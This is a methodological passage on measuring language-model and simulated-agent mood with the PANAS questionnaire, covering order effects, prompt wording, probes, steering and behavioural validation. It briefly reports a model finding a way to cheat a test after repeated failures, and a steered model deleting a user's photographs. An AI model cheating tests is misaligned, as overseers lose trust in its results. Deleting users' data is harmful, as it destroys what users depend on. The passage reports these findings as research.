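If each item has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of a PANAS total depends on how the items vary together. If the ten PA ratings vary independently, their total would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √10, or about 0.9 points. If they all rise and fall together, it would be 3 points. Carry-over would tend to make them move together, so the actual figure could approach 3 points.

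In that study, answers varied more between runs when models reasoned before answering, even though the models mostly assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. This comparison included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, but the researchers ran it at temperature 0.6, so random sampling contributes to the variation too. Models also varied less when playing a Buddhist monk than when answering as an ordinary assistant, and more when playing somebody with schizophrenia. A researcher studying Marta should therefore measure order effects with Marta's prompt and not rely on the model's self-ratings.

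CAPE presented the items one by one in a conversation, as did Tosato and colleagues. If a model gets the PANAS as a single list, the prompt also contains the words it hasn't rated yet, so order effects could be larger or smaller than in those studies.

#### Newer survey tests

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) includes repeated runs with the items in a fixed order, a control that the PANAS studies lack. Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire, in a single prompt, as each of 1,141 simulated people. It did this three times with the items in the same order and once in a random order that differed from person to person. The fixed-order runs show how much the answers vary when the order stays the same.

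Under random order, average scores on the five-point scales rose by 0.05 to 0.30. The same shift in every PANAS word would add 0.5 to 3 points to a total. But the random order also mixed the five-point items with yes-or-no questions, and according to the paper, this explains part of the rise. That part wouldn't occur with the PANAS, which has only one type of question.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested a much simpler change in a study of attitudes to affordable housing, varying whether questions about nearby or distant housing came first. The main estimate of distance's effect shifted by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open models, and all four shifts were statistically significant. The human shift was 0.036 and not significantly different from zero. The paper didn't directly test the difference between models and people, so it doesn't claim that models are more sensitive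 to question order.

An order effect of one to three points on a PANAS total seems plausible for some models, and others may show almost none. A three-point error would be minor in a study of whether Marta notices that her shop has burned down, but serious in Regan and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without context, where the difference in highest NA was 1.3 points.

### The order of the answer options is a separate problem

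Shuffling the PANAS items changes where words such as "nervous" appear, but the answer scale still runs from 1 to 5 on every form. If a model tends to choose the first option, or the digit 3, it can do so for all twenty words in every run. This tendency is then part of the model's general bias, which shuffling the items doesn't remove.

Reversing the answer options can change a model's score substantially. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested this with a 21-question depression inventory whose answers run from 0 to 3, reversing and relabelling the options so that higher numbers meant less depression. A consistent model would have got the same result after the scores were converted back. GPT-4o mini and Llama scored significantly lower, enough to move them to a different severity category, while Qwen scored slightly higher. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also found inconsistent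 answers after a reversal, in tests of sexism, racism and morality. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) had already reported the problem for Llama 2 and ChatGPT.

In the CAPE study, the effect of option order depended on whether the model could see its earlier answers. When each question was asked separately, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer under all three option orders for 45% of the items. This rose to 91% when the conversation included the earlier questions and answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8% and 26%. Greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, since a model can be consistent by following the pattern of its previous answers.

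The format of the answer options matters too. In their reliability study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Huang and colleagues found that reversing the scale changed average trait scores by at most 0.16. But about 3% of their 2,500 setups gave very different personality profiles, and nearly all of these used digits as labels, a descending scale, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese. The model had probably matched digits to the wrong answers. It's therefore best to use the normal ascending scale for the main PANAS results and a reversed scale only as a check.

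That check could follow Song and colleagues, who averaged the results from both directions of the scale, but it won't remove every error in the answers. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had one model write an argument for a given position and a second copy identify that position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The second copy often got it wrong, for example reading "agree" as "agree strongly". Repeating the second step five times with shuffled options and averaging the results didn't substantially improve accuracy. If a model misreads the text, averaging over shuffled options doesn't correct the error, because each answer is based on the same misreading.

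### Choosing a set of orders

A researcher can improve on independent random orders without many more prompts. The table uses the same drift of 0.02 per place and includes no other noise.

| Design | Prompts per situation | SD of the drift's error in PA − NA | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 0.53 | Any position effect, and carry-over |
| Ten random orders | 10 | 0.17 | Some of any position effect, and carry-over |
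| A random order and its reverse | 2 | 0 | Uneven position effects, and carry-over |
| Balanced set of 20 orders | 20 | 0 | Carry-over |
| Each word in its own prompt | 20 | 0 | No order effects, but a different test |

Reversed pairs are the most efficient method. The second form lists the 20 words in the reverse order of the first, so a word in place 3 on one form is in place 18 on the other, and every word's average place is 10.5. If ratings drift steadily from the first place to the last, the drift affects every word's average rating equally. Reversed pairs don't balance uneven effects. For example, if a model overrates only the first word on each form, the average ratings of two words each include half of that error, and the other eighteen include none.

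**A balanced set** puts every word in every place exactly once, which equalises any position effect, whatever its shape. The easiest way to make one is to move the first word to the end, over and over, until there are twenty orders. But each word then nearly always follows the same neighbour. A better method is to number the words from 1 to 20 and begin with

1, 2, 20, 3, 19, 4, 18, 5, 17, 6, 16, 7, 15, 8, 14, 9, 13, 10, 12, 11.

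Each further order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 20 becoming 1. Over the full set, every word also comes immediately after every other word exactly once. Statisticians call this a Williams design. The design spreads carry-over evenly, so "afraid" doesn't always benefit from following "scared". But PA and NA still move towards each other, as in the earlier example.

Putting each item in a **separate prompt** removes order effects completely and requires as many prompts as a balanced set. For Regan and colleagues' stories, either design would need ten times as many prompts as reversed pairs.

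Separate prompts also change the test. In CAPE, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were stable across item orders but had the largest shifts in personality scores when Sandhan and colleagues switched from separate questions to a conversation. It isn't clear which version is more accurate. The team had both models play 32 fictional characters and compared the results with human descriptions of those characters. The average error was slightly lower for the conversation format, at about 6.4 compared with 6.8 for separate questions. Random answers had an error of 8.2, so neither format was especially accurate.

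For most studies, five random orders and their reverses would be a reasonable default. This takes ten prompts per situation, the same number as EmotionBench, but removes a steady drift completely. The benefit will be small if other noise is much larger than the order effect. For example, if PA − NA varies by 3 points between identical forms, removing an order error of 0.53 barely reduces the total error.

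#### Use the same orders before and after

To measure a change, the researcher should use the same set of orders for the baseline and the event. Suppose Marta gets one random order on an ordinary day and another after the fire. In the drift example, the two orders add an error with a standard deviation of 0.53 × √2, or 0.75 points, to the change in PA − NA. If she gets the same order both times, the error cancels, as long as the drift is the same in both situations.

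Regan and colleagues reshuffled the words each time they gave the questionnaire, so the agents with and without context probably got different orders for the same scene. Giving both agents the same order would have removed some noise from the comparison with no downside. The order should still vary from story to story, because otherwise a peculiarity of one order could affect the whole study.

#### Measuring the order effect directly

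A small pilot can show whether any of this matters for a particular model. The researcher picks a few situations and runs each one, say, thirty times in a fixed order and thirty times in random orders. If PA has a standard deviation of 1.5 with the fixed order and 2.5 with random orders, the part due to order is

√(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2.0 points.

Plotting the average rating at each position in the random orders would show any drift. To look for carry-over, the researcher can compare a word's ratings after a positive word with its ratings after a negative one. Running one form with all the positive words first and another with the negative words first is also worthwhile, since grouping had the largest effect in CAPE.

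### What ten shuffled runs represent

Ten shuffled runs give ten answers from one model to the same prompt about the same situation, so they vary for different reasons than answers from ten people would. EmotionBench reports a default PA of 28.0 ± 8.7 for people and 39.2 ± 2.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 8.7 measures how much people differ from one another, while the 2.3 measures how much one model's answers vary with the order of the items, plus any other variation between runs.

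A p-value based on these runs only helps the researcher judge whether this model, with this prompt, would still show a difference over many more orders. With enough runs, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Suppose the real difference between two situations is half a point and the scores for each have a standard deviation of 1. With ten runs per situation, a typical p-value would be about 0.28. With 100 runs per situation, the same difference would typically give a p-value of about 0.0005.

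Changing the prompt can easily affect the scores more than changing the order of the items. Regan and colleagues and the EmotionBench team both measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's default scores with the words shuffled, but Regan and colleagues' averages were 3.1 points higher for PA and 3.4 points lower for NA. Random variation between shuffles is very unlikely to explain these differences, which are about 4.0 and 4.7 times their standard errors even if the EmotionBench team used only ten runs, the minimum they report. The two teams used different instructions and answer labels, and possibly different versions of the model.

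The EmotionBench team tried other instructions with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the anger situations and got similar averages, so a new prompt doesn't always change the result. But Tosato and colleagues found that in models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the items caused more variation than shuffling them, though they compared only four such models.

To see what this means for a study's precision, let σ be the standard deviation between runs with different orders and τ the standard deviation between prompt wordings. With *m* wordings and *n* orders for each, the standard error of the average is

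√[τ²/m + σ²/(m × n)].

Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 2:

| Wordings | Orders per wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.14 |

Increasing the number of orders from ten to 1,000 hardly reduces the standard error, because all the runs share the same wording. Spreading ten runs over ten wordings reduces it by almost two thirds. The wordings need to be reasonable alternatives that keep the respondent, the time frame and the twenty words the same.

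The same reasoning applies to situations and models. For a claim about upsetting events in general, the researcher should first average the runs for each situation, then calculate the standard error from the spread between those averages. Ten runs of each of 175 situations provide at most 175 independent pieces of evidence, not 1,750. For a claim about language models in general, even a thousand runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo provide evidence from only one model.

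## Checking the scores against other evidence

A scoring model can give Marta the same PANAS scores on every run, whatever order the questionnaire's words are in, and still be wrong about her. Psychologists call a score reliable if it is consistent and valid if it reflects what the researcher says it measures. A program that computed an NA score by counting the gloomy words in Marta's story would be perfectly reliable, but it would miss her terror whenever she hid it behind cheerful small talk.

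Reliability does put a limit on validity. The correlation between a score and some outside measure can't normally be higher than

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the outside measure).

If the PANAS has a reliability of .90 and the outside measure has no error, the correlation between them can be at most .95, but it could still be zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes interviewing the model roughly 25 times on each of 41 questions about its circumstances. The model rated its own sentiment at 4.41 on average, on a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral. A judge model scored its consistency across interviews at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. Yet in 93.9% of responses, the model mentioned that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic thinks the model may have learned this disclaimer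 from training data, so it doesn't settle whether the ratings are accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also describes very consistent self-ratings and frequent warnings that the model can't introspect reliably.

### Matching the check to the claim

The evidence a researcher needs depends on whether the score is supposed to describe a character, a mood that affects an agent's behaviour, or something inside the network.

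| Claim | Main check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The scores describe how the character would feel | People rate the character after reading the same text | The scores don't follow people's ratings from one bad event to the next |
| The agent has a functional mood, a lasting condition that changes what it does | Its later behaviour in unrelated tasks | Agents with high and low NA behave alike |
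| The scores reflect a state of the model | Probes read before the question, and experiments that change the activations | The scores don't follow the probe, or follow unrelated probes just as closely |

Success in one row doesn't carry over to the others. A novelist can describe a terrified character accurately without being terrified.

Human ratings are the easiest of these checks to run, and also easy to pass for the wrong reason. Suppose half of Marta's events are good and half are bad. Readers give her an average NA of 13 after the good ones and 27 after the bad ones, and within each half the events vary with a standard deviation of 4. A model that gives every good event the same low score and every bad event the same high score would then correlate with the readers at

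7 / √(7² + 4²) = .87.

The model's scores don't distinguish a burned-down shop from a late delivery, even though the overall correlation looks excellent. The researcher should therefore calculate the correlation among the bad events alone, which would be undefined for this model because its scores for those events don't vary.

Readers also disagree with one another, which limits how strongly any model's scores can correlate with the readers' average scores. To estimate this limit, the researcher can split the readers into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. If that correlation is .80, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .89 for the whole group's averages, so even a perfect model could be expected to reach only about .94. Disagreement among the readers would not explain a correlation as low as .50.

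### Ratings and probes before and after the question

The most direct evidence on claims about the model's internal state comes from Martorell and Bianchi. They studied eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, and after every reply the researchers asked it for the four ratings from 0 to 9 (happy, interested, focused and impulsive). They didn't test the PANAS, which includes only one of the four words, "interested".

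They then compared the ratings with readings from four probes. To build the happiness probe, for example, they had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once told to be happy and once told to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions, adjusted for how much each activation varied, gave the probe's direction.

Two tests suggested that the probes worked. In the first, the researchers steered the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. A judge model then picked the reply that better expressed the intended state, and was right 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the concept. In the second, replies scored higher on the matching probe when the researchers told the model to sound, for example, happy or interested, and the difference was significant in 31 of the 32 combinations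 of model and concept.

The ratings followed the probes much better after the question than before it:

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers read the probe | Averaged over the model's last reply | At the start of its answer to the question |
| Combinations with a significant positive link | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Share of rating variance explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |
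| Average link for each concept (SDs of rating per SD of probe) | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The figures of 2.0% and 13.6% would correspond to correlations of about .14 and .37. Both leave out the combinations without a significant positive link, so they overstate how well the ratings matched the probes overall. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus also rose while the matching probe readings fell.

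#### What asking does

The reading before the question is an average over a whole reply, while the one after it comes from a single position, which could itself explain why their links with the rating differ. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also read the probe at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The rating's link with that reading was about as weak as with the earlier average, so the question, rather than the position, seems to explain the difference.

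The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations and removed most of the continuity between turns. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of .50, compared with only .12 between an ordinary reply and an answer to the rating question.

The internal state measured while an agent like Marta fills in the PANAS may have little to do with the state that shaped her last conversation.

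#### Ratings that match the wrong probe

A rating should follow its own concept more closely than it follows others. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations, while picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. The ratings favoured their own probes slightly more than they did with shuffled labels, so the match was poor but not pure chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe.

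The ratings also depended surprisingly little on whom the question was about. Self-ratings were linked to ratings of "the assistant" at 0.31 to 0.44 and to ratings of the user at 0.27 to 0.38. A PANAS study that interprets single words, for example by concluding that Marta is more "ashamed" than "afraid", relies on the kind of specificity that these ratings lacked.

Still, the ratings had some connection to these directions in the network. Steering a model along a probe while asking the matching question changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. The average difference between the two opposite steering settings was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. The evidence that this effect is specific to the probes is weaker. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions, and only 4 of the 8 probe effects were larger than all the random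 ones.

#### How far these results extend

Martorell and Bianchi compressed all the models to 4 bits, used one wording for each concept and didn't let the models reason before answering. The links didn't consistently get stronger in larger models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so leading models could behave differently.

The probes could also be wrong. They may detect the emotion a reply expresses rather than a state that exists independently of the conversation. A reading at the start of the answer may partly reflect the number the model is about to give, which would inflate the 13.6%. Martorell and Bianchi respond that a self-rating is a poor measure of emotion if it doesn't even follow the emotion in the model's last reply. This is a fair point about self-ratings, but it applies less to character ratings, because "Marta is terrified" can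 be the right answer even if no probe of the model's own happiness changes its reading.

### Comparisons by a developer

Anthropic has published similar comparisons for much more capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 correlates 7-point self-ratings from interviews about the model's circumstances with 57 emotion probes. The strongest correlations for Mythos 5 were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size. The ratings correlated at 0.40 with the "refreshed" probe and −0.37 with the "exasperated" probe, both in the expected direction.

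The square of 0.40 is 16%, which is close to Martorell and Bianchi's 13.6%. Anthropic also read the probes on the turn where the model gave its rating, so its figures don't measure the model's state before the question.

These are the strongest of 57 correlations, so the number of independent observations matters. Anthropic ran about 40 interviews per question but used only 41 questions. In the worst case, all the variation would come from the questions, with the model rating some topics low and others high in every interview. There would then be at most 41 independent observations, and the largest of 57 independent correlations would typically be around 0.40 by chance. The risk of such a chance result is probably smaller, because emotion probes overlap and Anthropic found correlations of similar size in other models. Correlating ratings with probes within each question would be a good way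 to rule it out.

Anthropic is also cautious about the probes because they respond to surface wording and context. Their readings became more positive when the researchers introduced the question as part of an interview by the company's model welfare team. An introduction to a PANAS form could easily have a similar effect. The model rated itself more negatively when the researchers added the interview questions to three transcripts in which it had drifted away from its usual assistant persona, so a self-rating from a fresh conversation may not describe the same model after hours of pressure.

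Anthropic compared probe readings from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a judge model's ratings of the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers. The correlations ranged from .18 for calm to .46 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is). In one answer, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it wasn't exactly distress. The judge rated the answer only 1.2 out of 10 for negative emotion, while the depression probes were two standard deviations above their average. The judge could have missed something, or the probes could have reacted to the topic.

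Anthropic notes that these probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, so here too a probe might pick up the feelings of Marta's customer. To check, a researcher could write pairs of scenes, one in which Marta is afraid and the customer is calm, and one in which their emotions are swapped.

The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 system cards don't list a comparison with emotion probes among their welfare tests, so there is less internal evidence to support these newer models' consistent self-ratings. The blogger thezvi warns in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that a company relying on self-reports and emotion representations could end up optimising those measures instead of welfare. If that happened, agreement between ratings and probes would be weaker evidence, because training could have improved both.

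### When a model doesn't report a state

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that a low NA score shows a model isn't in a negative state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they worked on neutral tasks. He then asked the models what had changed and gave them five possible answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

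The controls are the most useful part of the study for anyone planning a PANAS experiment:

- In a sham run, the researcher adds nothing, which shows how often the model reports a change anyway.
- Random directions disturb the model's output as much as the pain direction does, which tests whether the model notices only that something is odd.
- In a text-only condition, the model sees the words it wrote under the influence of the direction, but the direction is off. This shows how much it could guess from its own writing.

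Qwen2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials. The smaller models never named it in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the remaining combination, the model named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone.

The information was available inside the models, where a probe could distinguish pain from sadness at the point of reporting with 98% to 100% accuracy. The 7B and 8B models could learn to report the state with a little extra training. The state also affected the models' choices. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under a sadness direction.

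"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Ferrara had the steered models complete a sentence about how they felt, they used words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" more often as the dose increased. None of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain, so a model that doesn't choose "pain" from the list might be right. But a wrong name can't explain why the models nearly always reported no change. The PANAS includes both "guilty" and "ashamed", so giving it to the models under the same conditions would be informative.

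Pain may also be a special case. When Ferrara kept the direction active during the question, models still rarely named pain at about the dose used in earlier work. But in 6 of 20 comparisons for sadness and fear, they named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when judging a neutral passage. A state produced by artificially changing the activations also differs from one that develops over a story. The study's lesson for PANAS is therefore limited, but it matters that a model can fail to report a state that changes what it does.

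### Checking against later behaviour

EmotionBench included an early attempt to link emotion with behaviour. Huang and colleagues measured how often a model refused to answer after different situations. It refused 0% of the time when given no situation, 29.5% after a negative one and 12.5% after a positive one.

Positive situations also raised refusals from zero, so part of the increase seems to come from having any situation in the prompt. Negative situations raised refusals by 17 percentage points more than positive ones. This could mean that a bad mood makes the model less cooperative, but it could also be an effect of safety training. Developers train chat models to decline requests that look harmful, and a description of violence or humiliation could trigger that training without anything like a mood. It's also unclear how a mood should affect refusals, because an angry person might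 refuse more while a frightened one might agree to anything. The result is mainly of historical interest now, since both models and their safety training have changed a lot.

#### Questionnaires that agree with each other

Song and colleagues provide stronger evidence about behaviour, although they studied values and personality rather than mood. They gave eight open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, two questionnaires on values and two on personality. They also calculated how likely each model was to produce various prewritten replies to real requests for help or advice. Earlier human ratings had linked the replies to particular values and traits, so these likelihoods gave each model a second profile based on what it would tend to write.

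The rankings from the two values questionnaires had an average correlation of .74 with each other, and those from the two personality questionnaires .77. The values rankings had correlations of only .28 and .31 with the second profile, and the personality rankings only .11 and .26.

Noise in the questionnaires can't easily explain the gap. The reply profile's reliability would have to be about .13 to produce a correlation as low as .31 with a values questionnaire that has a reliability of .74 and measures exactly the same thing. The two methods don't seem inherently unrelated either, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with. The replies were fixed in advance, though, so the method doesn't cover everything a model might do in free conversation.

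Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Personality Illusion* that models' self-reported personality did not match their behaviour in tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a later paper by the same group, examines when and why self-reports do predict behaviour. A link seems more plausible when the question and the behaviour concern the same thing at nearly the same time. A "right now" PANAS given immediately before a decision should therefore be more likely to predict that decision than a general personality test would be, but a researcher would have to show this.

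#### A better behavioural test

A good test uses behaviour that a mood would change but the facts alone wouldn't. If Marta buys less stock after the fire, she may just have less money. How she interprets a vague message from a stranger is better evidence of her mood, because the fire gives her no new information about what the stranger wants.

It also needs to separate the score from the event. Agents that have been through a fire will probably have higher NA and act more warily than agents that haven't, even if the questionnaire adds nothing to simply knowing about the fire. To test the questionnaire itself, the researcher can run the agent several times through each history and fit

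behaviour = average for that history + b × NA + error.

b shows whether the agent acts differently in runs with a higher NA than in other runs of the same history. If b is close to zero, a researcher could predict the behaviour just as well from the list of events alone. A researcher can learn little from this test if Marta's NA is nearly identical in every run.

A PANAS study could also compare its scores with readings of the model's internal representations. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that representations of desperation grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped when it found a way to cheat the test. If NA stayed flat while these representations rose and fell, the questionnaire would be missing something relevant to what the model was about to do.

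### What if the agent is only a simulation?

A researcher who simulates a town, or a client for a trainee counsellor, could reply that none of this matters, because Marta is a character and the simulation only needs answers that people would believe. This is a good reply to the probe studies, since a simulated shopkeeper can be convincing even if the reading from the model's own happiness probe doesn't change.

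The reply still leaves two things to prove. The first is that the answers are accurate as well as believable. Readers might believe in a widow who stays sad for a year because they have read about similar characters in many novels, even if most real widows follow a different course. If the simulation is meant to teach us about people, its scores have to match data from people who have been through something similar. Believability is enough only for fiction, games and perhaps some kinds of training.

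The second is that the character's answers fit her actions. Song and colleagues also gave their models demographic personas. The personas shifted the questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real human differences, but they didn't shift the models' likely replies in those ways. If the same happens with mood, Marta could report terror on the PANAS and then chat happily with the inspector, with no reason in the story to hide her fear. That possibility matters when PANAS scores are used to predict what a simulated town will do after a fire.

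### A validation plan for one study

The following plan tests whether an agent playing Marta reacts to events much as readers would expect, and whether her mood affects what she does next.

1. **Set the pass marks before seeing any scores.** For example, among upsetting histories, Marta's NA should correlate with readers' ratings at .70 or more, and the average error should be under 3 points. Her NA should also predict one named behaviour.

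2. **Write 100 histories of similar length.** Sixty could be upsetting to different degrees, 20 ordinary and 20 good. The researcher uses 40 of them (20 upsetting, 10 ordinary and 10 good) to choose the prompt, then leaves the prompt alone and tests it on the other 60.

3. **Collect human ratings.** With 300 readers rating six histories each, every test history gets 30 ratings. If readers vary about as much as people in the "right now" norms, the standard error of an average NA is about 1 point. Readers should see exactly the text that the agent received.

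4. **Run the whole agent loop five times per history.** After each run, the program makes a temporary copy and gives it the PANAS twice, in a random order and its reverse. That produces 600 forms. A correlation of .70 across the 40 upsetting test histories would have a 95% confidence interval from about .50 to .83, so a narrow pass should count as provisional.

5. **Compare the agent with an outside reader.** A fresh copy of the same model, without Marta's role, rates her from the same text. If it matches the human ratings equally well, the agent's answers can still be good, but they give no sign of access to anything beyond the text.

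6. **Test behaviour in a copy that never sees the PANAS.** Marta receives the same vague email from a supplier in every run, asking to talk about her account. Two people who don't know the history rate how threatened she seems in her reply. The researcher then uses the formula above to see whether her NA predicts these ratings within each history.

7. **Measure the effect of asking.** Another copy fills in the PANAS before the email, and a further copy rates twenty items of shop stock from 1 to 5. If Marta's replies differ between the last two, the emotional questions affected her. If both differ from the copy that filled in nothing, any long form may have this effect.

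8. **Add internal measurements only for a claim about the model's state.** This requires a model whose activations the researcher can read. The probes should come from texts that don't use the PANAS words, and the researcher should read them before the form appears. NA should follow a distress probe better than it follows probes for interest or for the topic of fires. Steering along the distress probe should change NA more than steering along random directions does.

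The researcher should publish each result even if another part of the plan fails. For instance, if Marta's scores match the readers' but don't predict her reply to the supplier, the researcher has shown that the model can judge her feelings from a story, but not that she carries a mood from one scene to the next.
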